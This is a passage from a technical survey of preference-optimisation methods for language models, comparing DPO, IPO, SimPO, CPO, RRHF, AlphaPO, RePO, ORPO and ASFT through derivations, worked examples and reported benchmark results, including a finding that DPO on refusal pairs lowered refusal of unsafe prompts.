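DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when the training data prefers refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark from Gemma-2B-IT and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of pairs contained two refusals, and the one with the higher reward model score was labelled as better. DPO on these pairs cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. The pairs were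 badly suited to teaching refusal, since comparing two refusals gives no information about whether to refuse. But sampling both responses from the current model is common practice, and it produces more such pairs the better the model already behaves.

### How rarely trained models rank the preferred response first

The loss measures change from the reference, so the worse response can remain more likely than the better one even when the loss is low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs with π_θ(y_w) ≥ π_θ(y_l). This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares each response's probability under π_θ with its probability under the reference.

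On human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm, four publicly available preference-trained models, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama-2-7B-Chat, had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the accuracies to 53% or 54%. The unadjusted figures are below chance partly because people often prefer the longer response, and each additional token lowers a response's total log-probability.

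The theoretical optimum would be far more accurate. If 75% of judges prefer y_w and β is 0.1, the ideal DPO or RLHF policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y_w over y_l by 3^10, or about 59,000, which is enough to correct many of the reference model's errors. For the same four models, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β was between 93% and 99% without length adjustment. Real training evidently stops far from the optimum in DPO's derivation.

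Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the HH data. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap on pairs already ranked correctly.

This happens because the reference model starts with a higher probability on the worse response. Let c = log[π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)]. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when ρ ≥ c, or equivalently when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). In the worked pair c is 15, so at β = 0.1 the loss has to fall to 0.201 before the order changes. At a loss of 0.554, the worse response is still e^12 times as likely as the better one, even though the pair looks partly learned.

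IPO has a firmer limit because a perfectly trained IPO model has ρ = 1/(2τ), so it misranks every pair with c above that target. At τ = 0.05 the target is 10, and the worse response in the worked pair would end up about 150 times as likely as the better one, however long training continued. This result comes from a proof about the minimum of the loss, not from measurements of IPO-trained models. A smaller τ would raise the target but would weaken regularisation on all the other pairs.

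Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and their results show that a model can get better at classifying the dataset's responses while writing worse ones itself. As Pythia-2.8B trained, its ranking accuracy and its win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy kept rising.

### Responses that never appear in the data

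Some of this freedom would remain even with perfect optimisation. Azar and colleagues give an example with three actions, a uniform reference and a behaviour policy μ that picks y₁ and y₂ with equal probability and never picks y₃. The IPO loss then fixes only the ratio π(y₁)/π(y₂). If judges always prefer y₁ to y₂ and τ = 1, the ratio must be e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ could be roughly 62%, 38% and 0%; 31%, 19% and 50%; or 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%. These and infinitely many other policies give the same minimum loss.

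Only one of them is the policy that IPO is meant to find, and the data don't determine which. The best policy gives y₃ 23% if it always loses to the other two actions and 44% if it always wins. Gradient descent from the reference, with a separate logit for each action, would leave y₃ at about 33%. That is a reasonable default, but it comes from the training procedure and the starting point. A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so it lacks even that default. Text datasets also contain only a handful of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt, so the data don't determine the probability of nearly any response, just as they don't for y₃.

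### Whether a fall is harmful

Some researchers reply that a fall is to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument of this kind. Suppose the preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference's own outputs, as they roughly do if developers first fine-tuned the reference on them. Their average log-ratio is then

E_{y∼π_ref}[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

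which is negative for every policy except the reference itself. Any training that changes the policy, however good, must lower these responses on average.

The identity is correct, but it does not prove that DPO must lower the probability of preferred responses, because real references match those responses only approximately. Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO raised that probability, as did plain DPO on pairs with low CHES scores. If both responses in each pair come from the reference, only the average log-probability over all preferred and dispreferred responses has to fall.

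A better defence is that the preferred response is one good answer among many, so a policy that has learned to write something better should give the preferred response less probability. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has produced many successful models. The size of the fall therefore matters less than what the model writes instead, which developers can't learn from log-probabilities on the dataset and have to check by sampling from the trained model.

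### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add the fine-tuning term −λ log π_θ(y_w), as CPO does, or a length-averaged form of it, as ORPO does. If both log-probabilities fall by 5, the total loss then rises by 5λ. In the gradient example above, where DPO's weight on the pair starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1, any λ above 0.025 makes the better response's probability rise. However, the term adds another parameter to tune and pushes the policy to imitate the dataset even where it could do better.

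In the SORRY-Bench experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when the filter kept more. Filtering needs one pass of the model over the data, but it throws away most of the labels.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* applies the fine-tuning term to the data used to train the reference model, and optionally to pretraining data as well. This protects more than the preferred responses and avoids keeping the reference model in memory, but the developer needs access to the original data.

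Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, propose two losses known as EXPO. The first adds λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) to a logistic loss on plain log-probabilities. The penalty is exactly the average fall that the argument above treats as inevitable, and a developer can estimate it from the reference's outputs without any preference labels. It therefore requires a supply of such outputs. The second loss is

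(p_θ − [λ p_ref + 1 − λ])², where p_θ = π_θ(y_w)/[π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)],

and p_ref is the same quantity for the reference. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so equal falls leave it unchanged and it offers no protection against displacement. Both losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO in tests with Pythia-2.8B, which suggests that their advantage there did not come mainly from preventing displacement.

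DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the preferred response only when it falls below its reference probability. It replaces ρ in the DPO loss with

ρ − λ max(0, log[π_ref(y_w)/π_θ(y_w)]).

When the log-probabilities of the worked pair fall to −35 and −26, plain DPO's loss improves to 0.437, but the penalized loss with λ = 5 rises to 1.24. The penalty requires the reference model and a choice of λ. It penalizes harmless drops in a winner's probability as well as harmful ones, and it doesn't protect responses outside the set of winners.

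Another approach is to change the divergence. χPO, by Huang and colleagues (2024), combines the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. The score becomes u + log u, where u = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). Suppose one response's probability is unchanged and another response has a reward 1 higher. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum multiplies the second response's probability by about 22,000, and the χPO optimum multiplies it by about 9. This limits increases based on rewards that the data support poorly, but it also slows justified changes. Equal proportional falls in both responses' probabilities no longer cancel exactly, because the score includes u as well as log u. Once both ratios are close to zero, however, log u dominates and the loss behaves like DPO's again. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*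 (2026) looks for divergences that resist displacement and still allow a DPO-style derivation, including nonconvex ones.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines three loss terms and uses no reference model. The first raises the probability of the preferred response, as in fine-tuning. The second penalises low probabilities for individual tokens of the rejected response, and the third widens the gap between the two responses until it reaches a fixed margin. At the default settings, the second term becomes substantial once a rejected token's probability falls below about 29%, so it resists much of the ordinary lowering of rejected responses in preference training as well as extreme suppression.

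The SLIME paper reports results for three models of three to four billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of ten, SLIME beat DPO on all three, for example by 6.15 to 5.15 on Gemma3-4B. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, DPO did better on Llama3.2-3B. Removing the fine-tuning term from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one part, while removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74.

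Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's poor scores in the same tests to "unlearning" of good responses, but they report no log-probabilities to confirm this. They also used one fixed setting for each rival method. SLIME adds seven parameters to tune, and they chose at least one, the exponent in the second term, by comparing scores on the same benchmarks.

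## Reference-free scores: SimPO and its relatives

SLIME is one of many losses that don't use a reference policy. The best known is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained. Removing the reference saves some computation but also removes what ties DPO to the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. Something else then has to keep the policy from drifting, and DPO's derivation no longer explains why the loss should work.

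### What a uniform reference assumes

If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the two reference terms in DPO cancel, leaving CPO's preference term, which compares plain log-probabilities. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) derives the term this way, mainly to avoid storing and running a second model.

Assuming a uniform reference changes the optimal policy. The KL-penalised optimum becomes proportional to exp(r(y)/β), so two responses with equal rewards must be equally likely. With an ordinary reference, they keep the ratio of their reference probabilities. In the worked pair, the reference makes the worse response e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as the better one, largely because the better one is twice as long. If both had the same reward, DPO's optimum would keep that ratio, while the uniform-reference optimum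 would reduce it to 1. Similarly, an SFT model already gives a jumble of words a much lower probability than a fluent sentence, but under a uniform reference the reward alone has to account for the difference.

"Uniform" can also mean two things. Xu and colleagues use a distribution that is uniform over whole responses, which exists only if responses have a maximum length. *AlphaDPO* (2024) describes SimPO's implicit reference as uniform over the vocabulary, so a response of n tokens has probability V^(−n), where V is the vocabulary size. This adds n log V to DPO's score. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log V is about 11.8, so the better response in the worked pair, which is ten tokens longer, would gain about 118 more than the worse one. Dividing each score by the response's length reduces the extra term to log V for both responses, so it cancels when the scores are compared. SimPO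 without its margin is therefore exactly length-normalized DPO with a reference that is uniform over tokens.

### A constant margin in place of the reference gap

DPO's z, as rewritten earlier, is a policy gap in plain log-probabilities minus a reference gap, γ_ref = β[log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)], which acts as a margin that differs for each pair. For the worked pair at β = 0.1, γ_ref is −1.5. SimPO averages the log-probabilities and uses one constant γ for all pairs:

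L_SimPO = −E[log σ(β log π_θ(y_w)/n(y_w) − β log π_θ(y_l)/n(y_l) − γ)].

DPO's loss depends on how much the policy's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one has changed from the reference model's, whereas SimPO's depends on the policy's current preference. In SimPO, pairs that the SFT model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little weight from the first step, while pairs it ranks badly have a lot. The SFT model still influences SimPO, but only by providing the initial parameters.

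In the worked pair, averaging puts the better response first, but its lead of 0.3 is too small to meet the margin at β = 2 and γ = 1. To meet it, the averages must differ by γ/β = 0.5, so the geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities must be e^0.5, or 1.65, times the loser's. Because the required lead depends on this ratio, it can't be determined from γ alone. In their four main experiments, Meng and colleagues chose γ/β values from 0.12 to 0.8, which correspond to factors of 1.13 to 2.2.

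The logistic loss keeps falling after the gap passes the margin, so the margin is not a target like IPO's. When judges disagree, the margin exaggerates the majority's preference. If 75% of labels on a pair favor one response, the scaled gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10 without a margin and 1.78 with γ = 1. This may help a developer who wants the most popular answer, but the scores no longer give the right preference probabilities under Bradley–Terry.

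Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that a constant can replace γ_ref because the reference gap hardly varies. They plotted the gap's batch average during DPO training of Pythia-1B and found it in a fairly narrow range, but averaging hides most of the variation between individual pairs. They also suggest that a reference may give smaller margins to easy examples and larger ones to hard examples. The formula implies the opposite if an easy example is one that the reference already ranks correctly. Such a pair has a positive γ_ref, so DPO requires a larger policy gap from it than from a pair that the reference ranks wrongly.

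### Why SimPO averages over tokens

Meng and colleagues give three reasons for their score. One is that it matches how a model generates text. Generation doesn't use the reference model, so a response can have a high DPO score and still be unlikely to be generated. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a lower average log-probability for the winner than for the loser. SimPO removes this mismatch because it ranks responses by their average log-probability.

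SimPO's score, the average log-probability of a response, only loosely matches how models generate responses. Beam search often ranks candidates by this average, but Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard. Neither procedure searches for the response with the highest average.

A later experiment casts more doubt on this explanation. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, kept SimPO's logistic function and margin but replaced the average with a measure of how much log-probabilities vary from token to token. Their score doesn't change when the same amount is added to every token's log-probability, so it contains no information about the average. Their method still raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 49.0%. Their own run of SimPO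 reached 51.9%, so matching the generation metric can't be necessary for most of the gain.

SimPO saves a modest amount of computation. On eight H100 GPUs, it cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation that does not compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

The remaining reason, length bias, has the most support. Summed log-probabilities favor short responses, so when the winner is longer, as in the worked pair, training has to inflate the probability of long text to raise the winner's sum above the loser's. When the winner is shorter, its sum is often higher already, so the loss is low and the model learns little from the pair. Both effects push towards long outputs. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability of 0.82 for SimPO without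 length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalization. DPO falls in between because its reference term cancels part of the effect of length.

Averaging also changes the direction of each training step. In the worked pair, SimPO pushes the loser's total log-probability down with a coefficient of 0.12 and the winner's up with 0.06, because the winner has twice as many tokens. DPO's two coefficients are both 0.043. In the notation of the gradient condition for falling probabilities, the winner's probability falls under SimPO when g_w·g_l exceeds half of |g_w|², and under DPO when it exceeds |g_w|². If the winner is shorter than the loser, SimPO's threshold is higher than DPO's. Length normalization therefore offers no general protection against likelihood displacement, and it makes displacement easier when the winner is longer.

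Averaging also has a flaw, because adding predictable tokens to a response can raise its average log-probability even though it lowers the sum. For example, appending ten tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each to the worse response would raise its average from −1.8 to −0.95, above that of the better response.

### The original results and ablations

Meng and colleagues reported SimPO's main results in 2024 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. They trained the base models with SFT on UltraChat and then with preference data from UltraFeedback. For the instruct models, which developers had already tuned for chat, they sampled five new responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

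| Starting model | Before preference training | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 | 11.8 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat the best of eight rival methods by 3.6 to 4.8 points in each row, and the reported standard deviations of the raw win rates were about 1.0 to 1.5 points. This is a solid lead on one benchmark, but the methods were not tuned equally. All had the same four learning rates to choose from. SimPO also had twelve combinations of β and γ, while DPO had three values of β. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimPO's developers also chose the final model by its benchmark win rate. Choosing this way helps a method more when it has more settings to choose from. The figures for the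 weaker rivals should also be read with caution, because the SimPO paper's two results tables disagree about RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO on the Llama-3 base model.

The claim that SimPO hardly exploits length is only partly right. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, by as much as 26%. Meng and colleagues say its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, but on Mistral-7B instruct the raw rate is higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%.

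When a stronger reward model chose the preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO led DPO in length-controlled win rate, 53.7% to 48.2%, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. Li and Xu's figure of 51.9% comes from a rerun of this SimPO model with the same settings, and its difference from 53.7% is within the error of about 2.5 points that they observed.

The ablations are more informative than the ranking because they add or remove one part at a time. The next table again gives length-controlled win rates, this time for Meng and colleagues' ablations of SimPO and their later attempts to add its parts to DPO.

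| Loss | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalization is the most important part of SimPO. Without it, SimPO does worse than DPO on both models and produces long, repetitive text. On the base model, DPO with length normalization comes within half a point of SimPO, so length normalization can account for nearly all of SimPO's advantage there, even when the reference model is kept. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a strong length bias in that dataset. On the instruct model, where winning and losing responses have similar lengths, length normalization makes DPO worse, and something else must explain SimPO's ten-point lead over length-normalized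 DPO.

The margin improved SimPO by 4.7 points on one model and 1.2 on the other, but it did not help DPO, which already has a margin for each pair. Increasing the margin γ steadily raised the share of held-out pairs that SimPO ranked correctly, but the win rate of its generated responses rose at first and then fell. The average log-probability of winning responses also declined.

The RainbowPO paper, by Zhao and colleagues, combines the two kinds of margin by subtracting α times the length-normalized reference gap and 1 − α times the constant γ. Setting α to 0 gives SimPO, and 1 gives length-normalized DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a blend raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalized DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama-3-70B as judge. The reference gap may therefore contain some information that a constant lacks, though the evidence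 is weak.

### Deriving the score from maximum entropy

SimPO's inventors offered an intuition for their score and no derivation. Çağatan and Akgün supply one from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already linked this objective to a reward made from the model's own probability. The policy maximises

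E[r(y)] + α H(π), where H(π) = −E[log π(y)] is the entropy.

This is the RLHF objective with a uniform reference, since the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. DPO's derivation therefore carries over and gives

r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(y)/α).

The last term again cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves CPO's preference term, with summed log-probabilities and no margin. To get SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün then add length normalization and the margin γ, and they state that neither follows from the derivation. The derivation therefore justifies only a loss without length normalization, and SimPO did worse than DPO when it was removed.

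Nor can one simply make the temperature α depend on length. Replacing α with α/n(y) in the formula for the reward turns its last term into α log Z(x)/n(y). The difference between two rewards then contains

α log Z(x) · [1/n(y_w) − 1/n(y_l)],

which vanishes only if the responses have the same length or Z(x) happens to equal one.

A different objective comes much closer. Suppose the bonus is for average surprise per token, so that the policy maximises E[r(y) − α log π(y)/n(y)]. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, gives

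r(y) = α log π*(y)/n(y) + α/n(y) + c,

where c is the same for every response to the prompt. In a difference of rewards c cancels, and the leftover is α[1/n(y_w) − 1/n(y_l)]. With α = 2 this is −0.1 for the worked pair and about −0.002 for responses of 400 and 300 tokens. SimPO's averaged score is therefore almost exactly right for this objective, though the objective is no longer an ordinary entropy bonus. The margin still has to come from elsewhere, for example from the model of judges who sometimes abstain.

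### Online tests of the entropy bonus

If entropy regularisation explains SimPO's stability, it should also stabilise online training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and optimised the policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no value model. One set of runs used the usual KL penalty, and the other used the per-token bonus −β log π_θ(y)/n(y), with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

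The runs with a KL penalty were stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At the same rate, the runs with an entropy bonus soon over-optimised at every β, meaning that the learned reward kept rising while the summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest improved on its SFT model, but it did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero, so the improvement came from the low learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every β even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its SFT model.

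When the policy drifts towards text that is improbable under the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus can reward the drift because it grows whenever the policy's own outputs become less probable. The bonus shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the over-optimised ones. Reversing its sign, so that the policy was rewarded for low entropy, prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but no value of β worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

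Each configuration had a single run, so the middle model's odd behavior could be chance. All the evidence also comes from one easy task and fairly weak models. Still, the entropy bonus's failures are unsurprising, because it pulls the policy towards random strings of tokens. These failures suggest that SimPO's offline stability has causes other than the entropy term in its derivation. They don't show that SimPO is unsound, because it never samples new text for a reward model to overrate.

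### What keeps SimPO near its starting point

Meng and colleagues name three such causes: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many kinds of task, and the general ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting. They found that SimPO's KL divergence from the SFT model stayed reasonably small, and that a larger β reduced it, though less sharply than in DPO. They measured the divergence on the winning responses in held-out data, so the results give little information about how far the policy had moved on text it generates itself.

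Of the three, the learning rate has the clearest evidence. After users complained that the released Llama-3 model had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates. The table compares its length-controlled win rate with its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
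| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model gained 13 to 19 points in chat and kept its other abilities. At the highest rate, it gained another 9 points in chat but lost about 20 points on mathematics. The learning rate made little difference to Gemma-2-9B, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why.

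Çağatan and Akgün saw a similar dependence on the learning rate in offline runs with Pythia-1B. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that suits DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin they tried, and larger margins made log-probabilities fall further. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did well. A low learning rate limits how far the parameters can move in one pass over the data, but it is a crude substitute for a penalty because it restricts useful and harmful changes alike. The safe rate also has to be found again for each model.

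Using a reference policy does not guarantee that a model keeps its maths accuracy. On an earlier version of the Llama-3 instruct data, GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO, which uses a reference policy. Accuracy stayed higher with losses that include a fine-tuning term, such as CPO (67.4%) and the odds-based ORPO (64.6%). But when Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO on the newer data, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1% while the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. They also warn that, without regularisation, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model.

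### CPO and RRHF

CPO sums log-probabilities and adds a fine-tuning term. Xu and colleagues designed it for machine translation after finding that human reference translations were often worse than a model's. For translations into English, one automatic evaluator scored the output of their 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA, higher than the human reference 73% of the time. Fine-tuning on such references limits a model to their quality. For each sentence, they therefore took translations from ALMA, GPT-4 and a human, scored them with two automatic evaluators, and used the best and worst as a preference pair.

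They justify the uniform reference with a theorem. If the reference were the ideal policy that training aims for, the DPO loss plus a constant would never exceed the loss with a uniform reference, so lowering the second lowers a ceiling on the first. The inequality is easy to check. Let m be the ideal policy's scaled gap for a pair, and z the trained policy's. For any m ≥ 0,

log(1 + e^(m−z)) ≤ m + log(1 + e^(−z)),

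and m does not depend on the policy being trained. But the bound can be loose. When m is large, the left side keeps falling almost in proportion to z, while the right side flattens out once z passes a few units. Lowering the ceiling then says little about the loss underneath it. The theorem also concerns an ideal reference that nobody has, so it doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO as people use it.

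CPO training on about 22,000 sentence pairs, adjusting only 0.1% of the parameters, brought the 13-billion-parameter ALMA translation model level with GPT-4 or above it. The main comparison averages three automatic evaluators, two of which were also used to label the training pairs, and this probably inflates CPO's scores. Summed log-probabilities should do less harm in translation than in chat, because two translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths. In Meng and colleagues' chat experiments on Mistral-7B instruct, CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. CPO had a higher win rate than SimPO on Arena-Hard, which has no correction for length (22.6% against 21.0%), but a lower one on AlpacaEval 2 with the correction (23.8% against 32.1%).

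*RRHF* (2023) applies a hinge without a margin to the same averaged score as SimPO, so the hinge is zero once the winner's average is higher. The worked pair already meets this condition, so RRHF would train on it only through its fine-tuning term, while SimPO would keep widening the gap. On the Mistral-7B base model, RRHF's length-controlled win rate was 11.6%, ten points below SimPO's, so the averaged score alone evidently does not explain SimPO's results.

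### AlphaPO, RePO and adaptive margins

AlphaPO changes the shape of the score. Let p(y) again be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that SimPO's scaled score is β log p(y). Gupta and colleagues replace it with

β · (1 − p(y)^(−α))/α,

which approaches SimPO's score as α approaches zero. At α = 1 the score is β(1 − 1/p), and at α = −1 it is β(p − 1). In the worked pair p is 0.223 for the winner and 0.165 for the loser. With β = 2, the scaled gap is 0.12 at α = −1, 0.60 for SimPO, 0.91 at α = 0.25 and 3.14 at α = 1, so a margin that suits one α will not suit another.

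The derivative of this score with respect to log p is β p^(−α). A positive α therefore pushes harder on whichever response has the lower average probability, and a negative α pushes harder on the other. A developer can use α to partly control how fast the losing response's probability falls and how much the winner's falls with it. Gupta and colleagues took the formula from f-DPO, an extension of DPO to other divergences, where no α had beaten ordinary DPO. They attribute their better results to combining the formula with length normalization. On the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they report AlpacaEval 2 win rates 7% to 10% higher than SimPO's in relative terms, which would be three to five points on a win rate of 45%. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaPO was only competitive. AlphaPO also requires tuning α in addition to the learning rate, β and γ.

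RePO goes the other way and removes a parameter. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, apply a hinge to the difference M between the two average log-probabilities:

max(0, γ − M).

RePO has no β, and its γ corresponds to SimPO's γ/β. It gives equal weight to every pair below the margin and no weight to those above it. For the worked pair, M is 0.3, so the loss is 0.2 at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0.2. Wu and colleagues prove that SimPO's gradient approaches RePO's as β goes to infinity with γ/β fixed. This holds only after dividing SimPO's gradient by β, since otherwise it grows without limit, but optimisers such as Adam largely cancel such constant factors.

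In the RePO paper's tests, SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, then levelled off close to RePO, whose AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 51.1% for Llama-3-8B and 66.6% for Gemma-2-9B. Between steps 200 and 400, the share of pairs past the margin rose from 48% to 58%, so about half the data no longer affected training. RePO differs from RRHF on pairs only in having a margin and no fine-tuning term. In Meng and colleagues' run on the same Llama-3 data, RRHF's win rate stayed below 38%. Different groups tuned the two methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the margin, the fine-tuning term or both matter more than the choice between a hinge and a logistic function. RePO is still sensitive to the size of the margin, γ. If γ is too large, nearly every pair keeps affecting training and quality declines, as in SimPO.

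Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduce RMiPO in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. It keeps SimPO's score but varies the margin γ between pairs without using a reference policy. To set the margin, RMiPO compares how much adding the prompt raises the probability of each response. The margin is largest when the prompt favors the loser or neither response, and shrinks exponentially as the prompt favors the winner more. This is nearly the reverse of DPO's γ_ref, which grows with the reference's preference for the winner. They report better results than SimPO with 15% to 20% fewer training resources. When labels conflict, β can change where the loss is lowest, contrary to part of their argument for adapting only γ. For example, with 75% label agreement and no margin, the loss is lowest when the score gap before scaling by β is 1.10/β, so doubling β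 halves that gap.

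## Odds-ratio and pointwise losses

ORPO, like SimPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference policy. It also drops the separate fine-tuning stage, so developers can apply it directly to a pretrained model. To motivate the method, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in the HH data, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. Both kinds of response are dialogues, so a model that learns to write dialogue makes both more likely. ORPO adds a term to the fine-tuning loss to separate them. With this term, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses rose about as much as before, while those of the rejected responses fell.

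### ORPO's log-odds score

Let p(y) again be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ORPO's score is the log-odds

o(y) = log[p(y)/(1 − p(y))],

and its loss is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(o(y_w) − o(y_l)).

In the worked pair, p is 0.223 for the better response and 0.165 for the worse one. Their log-odds differ by 0.372, which gives a preference loss of 0.524. The fine-tuning term is 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, the preference term would add only 0.05 to the total.

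"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" describes odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to generate the response as not to. That would be true if p were the probability of the whole response, but p is an average per token. The model's chance of generating the better response is e^(−30), whatever its odds under ORPO's definition.

The ORPO paper uses odds instead of plain probabilities because odds should suppress rejected responses less. For pairs of probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, it found that differences in log-odds were spread more widely than differences in log-probability, so a smaller separation between the two responses is enough to lower the loss. Part of this effect is only scale, since a larger β would also widen the differences in log-probability. The two scores also nearly coincide when p is small. In the worked pair,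 the gap is 0.372 in log-odds and 0.300 in average log-probability. For responses with p of 0.9 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.81 and 0.12, so the choice matters mainly for text to which the model already assigns high probability.

Differentiating o(y) gives ∇log p(y)/(1 − p(y)), so the factor multiplying ∇log p(y) is 1/(1 − p(y)), which grows with the response's probability. It is about 1.3 for the better response in the worked pair and 10 for a response with p = 0.9. The ORPO paper states in one place that the factor amplifies the gradient when p is low, which contradicts its own formula.

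ORPO has no reference model, so it needs half as many forward passes per pair as DPO does when the reference model's outputs aren't cached. In the original tests on HH prompts, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the figure for the largest model was only 58%. These results are weak evidence that ORPO's advantage grows with model size, because they cover three small models and rely on one reward model's scores.

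### ASFT and its relation to ORPO

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, keep ORPO's score and its fine-tuning term but stop comparing the two responses. The preference term of ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) treats them separately:

−log σ(o(y_w)) − log σ(−o(y_l)).

The sigmoid undoes the log-odds, so σ(o(y)) is simply p(y), and the term equals

−log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l)).

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the better response as a "yes" example and the worse one as a "no" example. For the worked pair, the loss is 1.5 + 0.181 = 1.681.

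Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term equals ASFT's plus

log[p(y_w)(1 − p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1 − p(y_w))].

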